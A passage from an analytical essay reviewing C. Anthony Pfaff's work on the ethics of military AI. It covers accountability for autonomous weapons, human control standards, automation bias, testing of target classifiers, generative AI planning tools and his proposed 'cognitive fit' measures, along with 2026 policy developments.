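In the Texas article, Pfaff rejects closing the gap by holding commanders and operators responsible for whatever their machines do, whether or not they were at fault. He thinks it unjust to put soldiers in a position where they can do everything right and still take the blame. He also finds little precedent for it. When Staff Sergeant Robert Bales murdered 16 Afghan civilians, the Army held nobody above him accountable, partly because commanders share responsibility for a subordinate's crime only if they did something wrong or were negligent.

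Pfaff also objects on practical grounds that commanders who expected blame for every machine error would avoid the machines, which would defeat the purpose of having them. He therefore calls policies that assign such blame "alternate means to banning" autonomous weapons.

The point about fairness is strong, at least where the penalty is prison or a ruined career. The practical objection goes too far, because a rule that makes commanders cautious would still let them use the weapons where civilians are unlikely to be nearby, such as against missiles at sea. A government could also accept liability itself, paying compensation and admitting the wrong without punishing a blameless officer, so that the cost falls on the institution that chose the weapon.

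### How much control is enough

Pfaff looks to meaningful human control for a remedy, but there is no agreed standard for it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, has proposed a demanding one. Operators must have full awareness of the target area and its context. They must have time to consider the target, whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and what else it may harm. They must be able to call the attack off.

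Pfaff objects that weapons already in use do not meet this standard. Soldiers and commanders rarely have full awareness of a target area, and a soldier who has fired a rifle cannot stop the bullet. He finds it odd to ban future weapons for the same failing.

Pfaff is right about full awareness, which hardly anyone has in war. The comparison with a rifle is less convincing, because a soldier with a rifle chooses whom to shoot and the bullet arrives almost at once. An autonomous weapon may select its target long after anyone last looked at the area, and being able to call off the attack helps make up for that delay. An anti-personnel mine is a closer comparison in this respect, because it explodes without anyone choosing the victim, and most states have banned such mines.

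Pfaff's own standard is meant to fit the abilities and limits that people actually have. He avoids the common talk of humans "in", "on" or "off the loop", because people always have some part in a machine's decision, if only by designing it. Instead he sets four conditions, which spread responsibility over the whole life of a weapon:

- Acquisition officials, designers, programmers and manufacturers, as well as commanders and operators, must do their jobs with the war convention in mind.
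- Commanders and operators must know what the machine is doing, and enough about how it works to understand how it will interpret their instructions.
- They must be able to prevent violations, either by authorising every potentially harmful action or by monitoring the machine and stopping it.
- If operators cannot intervene, commanders should use the machine only where they can trust it to perform at least as well as human soldiers.

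Only the last of these permits fully autonomous weapons, and it would be difficult to apply. An army would have to know how often its soldiers kill the wrong people in a given setting, and then test the machine in the same setting.

Pfaff accepts that the conditions will not eliminate mistakes for which nobody is accountable, but he thinks it is possible "to reduce, if not close," this accountability gap. He still opposes a ban. He argues that a state owes the soldiers who defend it every advantage and as little risk as possible. He also quotes the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, who warns that soldiers may only pretend to follow rules that seem to forbid sensible tactics.

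These are real drawbacks of a ban, but they cannot rule out that a weapon is evil in itself. States ban poison gas even though it might also save some soldiers' lives. Pfaff partly recognises this when he says the duty to soldiers does not fully establish that the weapons are permissible. He still has to show that the gap is small enough to tolerate.

### Whether anyone is left to answer

Spreading responsibility could leave nobody with much of it. That depends on whether an army uses Pfaff's conditions to assign duties in advance or to divide blame afterwards.

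Assigning duties in advance does narrow the responsibility gap, because investigators can trace what looks like an accident to someone who skipped a test or ignored a limit. In February 2026 an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 156 people, most of them children. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) recounts that American targeting data still showed the school as part of a military compound, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the old data, not the technology. But a UN fact-finding mission found that the strike was probably a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Because there was a duty to verify, the outdated entry could be treated as a human failure.

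Dividing the blame afterwards can have the opposite effect. If twenty people each contributed a little to a death, each contribution may be too small to punish. If all twenty did their jobs properly, nobody is at fault under Pfaff's scheme.

Someone may still be able to answer for the death, because people can take responsibility without being to blame. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

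A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon could do the same, provided it is clear who made the decision. Pfaff's four conditions do not require a single person to make it. Adding that requirement would not close the gap as he defines it, since the commander might still be blameless. But it would give the dead person's family someone to ask why it happened, which they would not have if the decision were spread across a chain of people who each did a small part correctly.

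### Killing without a relation between persons

Sparrow's objection would still apply even if armies closed the responsibility gap. A machine has no reasons of its own, so it cannot have the relation to its victim that he thinks respect requires.

Pfaff illustrates this with a machine that passes sentence in court. It might weigh more evidence than a human judge, but it could not ask, as a judge can, whether it would have done the same in the defendant's place. By asking that, a judge may find reasons for mercy that nobody wrote down beforehand. The European Union gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Pfaff reasons that if it is wrong to let a machine decide someone's liberty, it seems worse to let one decide whether they live. This seems wrong to him even when the machine's judgment is correct.

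Pfaff concedes that, so far, only persons can show respect for persons. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, answers the objection by pointing out that no tradition gives combatants a right to a dignified death. Pfaff rejects this answer. For him, the objection concerns what moral agents owe each other, and a death can be disrespectful even if it is no more painful than any other. Sparrow also concedes that the relation survives where a human decides to kill, so the dispute is over fully autonomous weapons.

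Pfaff first replies that people who kill in war seldom meet their victims. An Islamic State fighter, for example, would not know whether a human or a machine had sent the bomb that hit him. This reply does little to answer Sparrow, who is concerned with the killer's reasons rather than the victim's knowledge. Pfaff himself does not think the reply settles the matter for civilians. He accepts that a state should not use autonomous weapons among foreign civilians if it would refuse to use them among its own, but says that a state at war might reasonably use them at home because they are less lethal.

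He then applies Applbaum's rule about leaving no one worse off. If autonomous weapons are more precise, and nobody dies because a soldier was enraged or exhausted, then no one is at greater risk than they would be without them. Choosing the weapons is then a way of respecting everyone affected, even though a machine stands between killer and victim.

An invented example shows where this can fail. Suppose an army occupies a district with 500 drivers and 500 farmers. In a year, its soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians: nine drivers who approached checkpoints too fast and one farmer. A machine would wrongly kill only four, but three of them would be farmers, because it sometimes mistakes a hoe for a rifle. The machine would cut total deaths by more than half, but it would triple a farmer's risk of being wrongly killed, from one in 500 to three in 500. It fails Applbaum's rule because it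 leaves the farmers worse off.

Pfaff could answer, as he did about the Gulf War drug, that the rule concerns what people would choose without knowing their own chances. Someone who did not know whether they were a driver or a farmer would choose the machine. But the farmers do know, and the army would too once it had tested the machine. Asking them to ignore that knowledge comes close to adding up lives, which Pfaff's appeal to individual rights was supposed to prevent. The example is also realistic. In the Texas article, Pfaff notes that AI used in hiring, security and criminal justice has shown biases that its developers and users may not have had, and he expects that similar biases could enter targeting.

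The army could do better by putting the machine at the checkpoints and leaving soldiers in the fields. If the error rates held, one driver and one farmer would die, and neither group would be worse off than before. Pfaff's reply therefore works if the army tests for errors group by group and limits the machine accordingly. It also depends on the army fighting no more than it otherwise would, which may not hold if governments are more willing to use force when weapons are safer.

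Even then, Sparrow could say that the army's planners had respected the population in general, but that nobody had considered the particular person the machine killed. The rules allowed the machine to shoot, and no one was there who could have spared him. Pfaff's reply gives a reason to accept this loss but doesn't remove it.

### Pfaff's proposals

Most of Pfaff's proposals concern rules that states should agree on. He wants the United States to work with other countries developing AI on updating the laws of war. Operators would have to justify their trust in a machine's judgments, use it only in the conditions it was designed for, and stop when those conditions change. States would also set standards for holding officials, designers, programmers and manufacturers responsible, and specify when each kind of system may be used. They would use force short of war only in response to aggression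 and only when that force is very likely to succeed, and they would take steps to avoid escalation. They would restrict exports to countries with a poor record of following the rules.

At home, Pfaff wants military leaders to explain the ethics of AI to the public, the press and Congress. He also calls for rotating operators and looking after their well-being, as he does in the Texas article.

Pfaff comes closest to naming a person who must answer for a machine in his rule about justifying trust. The rule places much of the burden on operators, who may know the least about how the machine was built and have little say in whether to use it. This would be fair only if his standards for designers and officials were just as definite.

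### Policy and practice in 2026

American policy is close to what Pfaff defended in 2020. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that this does not require manual control. A human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The primer also notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, the United States does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

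In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego worried that haste would weaken the directive, and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego 2026). The order also reopened the question of what the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Pfaff had already grouped decision-support systems with weapons in 2020.

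The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target date for the command's initial capability is October 2027.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes firmer draft rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. They would require operators to be able to intervene, systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon to keep a register of failures and near misses. Such records would make Pfaff's conditions much easier to enforce.

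Another Pentagon policy is hard to reconcile with Pfaff's wish to hold manufacturers responsible. In January Hegseth required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Liang, the Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It is hard to hold a supplier responsible for uses it was not allowed to refuse, though it can still answer for defects in its product.

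Autonomous weapons may also have begun killing civilians. Moffett describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which drones beyond their operators' control used AI to find fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three people running for shelter, killing them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, and thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. If so, the case does not show a responsibility gap, because people chose what the drones would look for. There would be a gap if the target had been lawful and the drones properly tested, but one had still gone astray.

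In August the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously. By early September more than 70 states supported moving ahead with treaty negotiations. In 2020 Pfaff called proposals to eliminate or strictly reduce the use of such weapons "off base", but he wanted new international law on who is responsible for them.

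Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, doubts that better rules of this kind are enough. She argues that work on "responsible AI" mostly focuses on making weapons comply with the law, and that something can be lawful without being ethical. She sees responsibility as a relation in which one person answers to another, and everyone affected by an attack counts as a human, not a data point. She wants people to ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future.

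Her criticism applies to Pfaff's four conditions, which are mostly about designing and supervising weapons so that they follow the rules. It applies less well to his overall argument, since he takes seriously the relation between persons that Sparrow describes and worries about making force too easy to use. But he thinks competition between states leaves the United States little choice but to develop the technology. That makes her question hard to act on, because a government might conclude that autonomous weapons will make the future more violent and still feel bound to build them.

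Jacob Scott, an Army chaplain, sees less of a problem than Pfaff does. In an essay for War Room, apparently from about 2019, he argued that autonomous weapons raise no fundamentally new dilemma. He was giving his own view, not the War College's. In his view, if a machine finds and kills someone, the act still rests on a human decision to use it, and learning machines change this only by degree. He also wrote that a commander who employs any weapon is accountable for its effects. If that means accountable even without fault, it is the policy Pfaff thought would amount to a ban.

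## When a commander may trust a machine

American units in Iraq used a decision-support system to choose the safest roads for their convoys, based on records of past attacks. Pfaff writes in the *PRISM* article that the system once recommended a road that had been among the most dangerous in the area. Convoys had stopped using the road, so no new attacks were recorded there, and the software began rating it as safe. The convoy that took it was attacked, and American soldiers died.

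The software had not malfunctioned. It relied on records of recent attacks without allowing for how many convoys had used the road, and there are no attacks to record on a road nobody uses. An officer who had served in the area for a year would probably have known why the road was quiet, but one who had arrived the week before might have had only the recommendation to go on.

Pfaff's view of what justifies an operator's trust in a military AI system has changed over time. In 2020 he put much of the burden on operators to understand the machine and justify their trust in it. In 2023 he and three Army officers described how to test the machine and its data. By 2026 he thought that testing the machine alone could not justify trusting it to plan an operation or predict what an enemy would do.

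### Automation bias and the USS Vincennes

People often accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Pfaff and colleagues expect this automation bias to get worse as machines become more complex, especially in combat, where people have little time and may be glad to shift responsibility to the machine. They cite a study of military decision-support systems in South Korea, which found that institutional pressure, established computer infrastructure and support from senior managers increased trust more than the machine's performance did.

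In his 2026 commentary, Pfaff distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, the properties that justify it. The Korean finding suggests that an army can produce trust in a machine that lacks those properties.

The main example of automation bias in *Trusting AI* is the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. Pfaff and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis air defence system registered the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The crew trusted the machine and fired, although the aircraft's flight path and radio signature suggested it was civilian. They cite the defence writer P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* for this account.

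But the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members identified it as an F-14 and reported that it was descending towards the ship, which was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The investigators thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role.

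The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of automation bias, because the crew would have done better to believe the machine's data. Some of them may have trusted a label on a screen, but that label reflected an identification made by a person. The case better illustrates a problem with how machines present information. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings, which is easy to get wrong during a fight.

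### Testing a target classifier

*Trusting AI* draws on Project Ridgway, which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began in 2020 to try out commercially available AI. During an early exercise the corps commander, Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, asked, "How do I trust this system?" Pfaff and colleagues observed the exercises for two years. The system was mainly a classifier, a program that sorts objects in images into types such as tanks or artillery. People checked its results.

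They recommend that each classifier come with a "model card", which they compare to a soldier's service record. A commander could use it to check what the developers trained the model on, where it should not be used, how it performs and who is responsible for correcting it. A single accuracy figure is not enough. If a set of images contains 90 tanks and 10 artillery pieces, a model that calls everything a tank is 90 per cent accurate. A model that identifies 80 of the tanks and all 10 artillery pieces is equally accurate, but the first model will never find any artillery.

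A good card cannot make up for bad data. A model trained only on tanks in the desert may fail to recognise one covered in snow, and an enemy may tamper with the training data or disguise equipment to fool the model. The team therefore wants staffs to monitor whether incoming data are accurate, complete, consistent and recent enough.

Staffs also need to check whether the model's confidence is justified. If it is 80 per cent confident in each of a hundred identifications, it should be wrong about 20 times. Pfaff and colleagues suggest that staffs investigate if the number of identifications analysts overturn is not close to 20. This test is useful, but a low number of corrections could mean either that the model is more accurate than its confidence scores indicate or that the analysts have stopped looking carefully.

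The team's most original proposal is a dial that commanders would use to set how much risk they accept. A controller would combine this setting with the model's confidence to determine how closely people should supervise each step. If both were low, people would verify every step. If both were high, the machine would handle everything up to the final authorisation, which a person would always give. Commanders would be accountable for where they set the dial and for the quality of the data.

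This would direct people's attention to cases where the machine reports low confidence, but it would not help when the machine reports high confidence and is wrong. Such a controller would probably not have flagged the road in Iraq if the software had reported high confidence that the road was safe.

A model's confidence score also leaves out what the object might be if the model is wrong. If a model is 80 per cent sure that an object is a tank, it matters a good deal whether the alternative is an empty field or a school bus. To address this, Pfaff and colleagues suggest training models to recognise things soldiers must not attack, or setting the dial lower where such things are likely.

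They call the choice between speed and human control a false dilemma, because people improve a system's performance by correcting it and updating its data. That is true over months, but when a decision is due in seconds, another human check still takes time. They admit this in their conclusion, and the dial would be unnecessary without a trade-off.

After observing three exercises, the team judged that the system made about as many errors as human analysts, or fewer. They give no figures, which is a serious omission because their ethical standard depends on the comparison. Under that standard, an AI-enabled process should do no more harm than people would do without it, and should not shift the harm onto a particular group.

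### Expertise the Army does not own

Pfaff and colleagues argue that the public has to trust officers to tell when an AI is wrong, just as a patient has to trust a doctor who uses AI for a diagnosis. They therefore want the military profession's own expertise to include knowledge of AI, covering the technology and the training, ethics and politics of using it.

The corps they observed was far from this. The government owned the algorithms' input data and results, but it did not own the algorithms or have direct access to them. Few people at the corps, if any, could have understood and altered them anyway. The Army had created three new codes to identify personnel with AI skills, but when the team searched its records, they found three officers with one of the codes and none with the other two. Creating and filling a new kind of post could take three years or more.

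Leaving this expertise to outsiders threatens the profession's standing. More immediately, a commander who cannot examine a model has to rely on the supplier to explain when it will fail, and the supplier has an interest in selling it. To avoid this, the Army needs enough people who can test algorithms independently, though it does not need to write them all itself.

Their main recommendations are about personnel:

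- Create more skill codes, so that the Army can find people with AI expertise in any branch.
- Consider a technology corps, managed like the existing logistics corps, to send specialists where they are most needed.
- Open technical posts to people from several branches.

They also want the Pentagon to allow local efforts like Project Ridgway, which can give soldiers experience with current technology while larger programmes are still in development.

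### Centaurs and minotaurs

Military writers often call a team in which a human directs a machine a "centaur", with a human head on an animal's body. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, the philosopher who joined Pfaff on the 2023 podcast, had argued that "minotaurs" were more likely, with the machine as the head and humans as the body. Machines were improving at analysis and planning faster than robots were improving at moving around a battlefield, so an army might use AI to direct its soldiers.

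In his own writing, Pfaff favours the centaur. In *Fighting with Data*, he wants designers to identify the points where people must intervene, and commanders to choose which decisions to keep. But his team's 2023 proposal partly resembles the minotaur. The commander would set the dial and a person would give the final authorisation, but in between, a machine controller would direct much of the staff's attention by deciding which cases a person needs to inspect.

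### Puzzles and mysteries

Generative AI raises a different problem because it can write plans and assess an enemy's intentions. Pfaff discusses Scale Donovan, a commercial planning tool, and draws on *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, an article he wrote with Blair Wilcox for the winter 2025–26 issue of the Army journal *Parameters*. Such a tool would produce a guess instead of calculating the answer if asked how terrain would affect an army's movements. Connecting the model to mapping and calculation software could fix this but would not show whether the resulting plan was good.

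Pfaff explains the difference with the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data can help find it. Identifying a vehicle in a photograph is a puzzle. A mystery, such as what an enemy commander intends, involves uncertainty that more data may not remove.

The usual case for trusting a model rests on validation, robustness, its record of success and failure, and expert judgment. These criteria work for a classifier because someone can eventually check whether a vehicle it labeled a tank was one. A plan is harder to check because its success may be due to luck, it may have been the best available even if it failed, and the staff never finds out what would have happened under the plans it rejected.

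Pfaff's argument is stronger for plans than for forecasts. If a system forecasts a 70 per cent chance of an attack a hundred times, a staff can count how often the attacks came. That record would be a reason to trust or distrust the system, though it would not show whether any single forecast was sound. Pfaff's best reply is that past performance offers little assurance in new situations. Wars provide few comparable cases, and an enemy may change its behaviour once it learns what the system forecasts.

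In the commentary, Pfaff goes further and says mysteries have no objectively correct solution. That does not fit his own example of enemy intent, because a commander who plans to attack at dawn has that plan whether or not anyone can discover it. The monograph gives a more careful account, in which a mystery may have a solution that people cannot recognise.

Pfaff draws on John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue in *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People who rarely see a system fail stop paying attention and lose the skills they would need to take over.

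An invented example shows when this would be true. Suppose a program makes ten errors in a hundred recommendations and a wary staff catches nine of them. A better program makes only two, but the staff has stopped checking, so two errors get through instead of one. But a program that made only one error in two hundred would be safer than the first even with nobody checking. Pfaff writes that systems more prone to failure are "typically safer", which is more than the argument supports.

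### The vehicles in the valley

Pfaff opens the monograph with a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. A model flags their formation as unusual because they are spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. The soldiers think the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable nearby. They look for further signs of either, while the model searches earlier reports for a precedent and updates its assessment as evidence arrives.

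This is abductive reasoning, in which people look for the most plausible explanation of what they see and revise it as they learn more. They cannot deduce a certain conclusion because they have no rule that covers the case, and they lack the many similar formations they would need to generalise by induction.

Suppose the soldiers begin by thinking the two explanations equally likely. They then learn of supply traffic that is four times as likely if the vehicles are protecting something as if they are a feint. The odds of protection are now four to one, so the soldiers should put its probability at 80 per cent, assuming one of the two explanations is right.

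That assumption may be wrong. Later in the monograph, Pfaff suggests that vehicles might spread out simply to avoid detection. They might also be lost, or the enemy might have arranged the supply traffic to mislead anyone watching. The calculation can divide confidence only among the explanations someone has thought of, so a machine could help a good deal by suggesting others. It could also do harm by offering one fluent explanation that stops the staff from looking for others.

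### Measuring cognitive fit

Pfaff proposes judging people, models, data and procedures together. He takes the idea partly from John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who compared armies to living things that survive by replacing their picture of the world when it stops matching reality. Pfaff's standard, cognitive fit, is how well the whole arrangement understands its surroundings and adapts to them. Similarly, an animal's senses are good enough if it survives, even though they are often wrong.

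He divides fit into three kinds and proposes 13 measures:

| Kind of fit | What it concerns | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Whether people get an accurate and usable picture | Fidelity; efficiency and survivability; scalability and flexibility; detection of anomalies and trends; representation of uncertainty; intelligibility |
| Inferential | Whether people and machines together produce good explanations | Plausibility; coherence; contextual fit; value in guiding action |
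| Output and adaptive | Whether decisions are good and improve with feedback | Output quality; responsiveness to feedback; capacity to reassess |

Staffs could measure some of these with familiar statistics. For anomaly detection, they could count the real anomalies a model finds, the ones it misses and its false alarms. To test how well it represents uncertainty, they could track how often it receives data unlike its training data. Others depend on judgment, and people would score each explanation, including the one that nothing unusual is happening, by how well it accounts for the evidence. Staffs would update all the scores in each decision cycle and watch for a decline.

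The measures could have helped with the road in Iraq. A system that represented uncertainty properly would have shown that it had no recent information about the road, which is different from showing that the road was safe. The staff could have learned from drivers' feedback why the traffic had stopped.

Pfaff reports no test of the measures. He lists what the metrics in each group "could include" and sets no passing scores. A trial could give similar staffs the same exercises, some with the measures and some without, and compare how many of the machine's mistakes they noticed. Without a test like this, nobody can tell whether a high score for fit leads to better decisions.

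Another problem is that a staff can fully assess the quality of a decision only after carrying it out, as Pfaff accepts. He found the same difficulty with reliability. Repeated scoring may show that a system is getting worse, but it helps less with the first important decision of a war. In the commentary, Pfaff notes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. A commander deciding whether to order a particular strike, however, cannot rely on being right often enough.

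The new standard also puts less emphasis on harm. In 2023 Pfaff's team asked whether an AI-enabled process would harm civilians and friendly soldiers less than people working alone would. In the monograph, Pfaff wants systems to account for legal and ethical limits, but none of the 13 measures is a direct count of the people wrongly harmed. An army could fit its surroundings well enough to win and still kill many civilians by mistake.

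### Advice that nobody can explain

In *Alien Oracles* (2025), an article in War on the Rocks, Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair discuss AI that cannot explain itself. Pfaff recounts their example of General Ulysses S. Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. Accepted principles called for secure supply lines and a safe base, but Grant left his supply lines behind, crossed the Mississippi without a protected line of retreat and moved between two enemy forces. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman did not see the possibilities Grant saw, but Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect AI to give commanders more advice that, like Grant's plan, seems wrong to experienced officers but may be right.

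Pfaff agrees that good judgment can be hard to explain, though he allows that Grant may simply have gambled under political pressure. He concludes that commanders need some way to assess such advice, and proposes judging it by fit. But several of his measures would count against hard-to-explain advice. He would score an explanation partly on whether it is consistent with existing knowledge and doctrine, and Grant's plan would have scored badly. Pfaff also wants "cognitive resonance", a term he borrows for how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A machine could score well on this by confirming what commanders already believe.

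However, Vicksburg is weak evidence for following unexplained advice. People remember the unorthodox plans that worked and forget many of those that failed. Grant's superiors could also question him, and dismiss him if he was wrong. A commander has better reason to follow a machine's unexplained advice if it has often been right in similar cases, or if the staff can try it on a small scale first. Neither would have helped Grant much, because he could not test his plan by sending half his army across the river.
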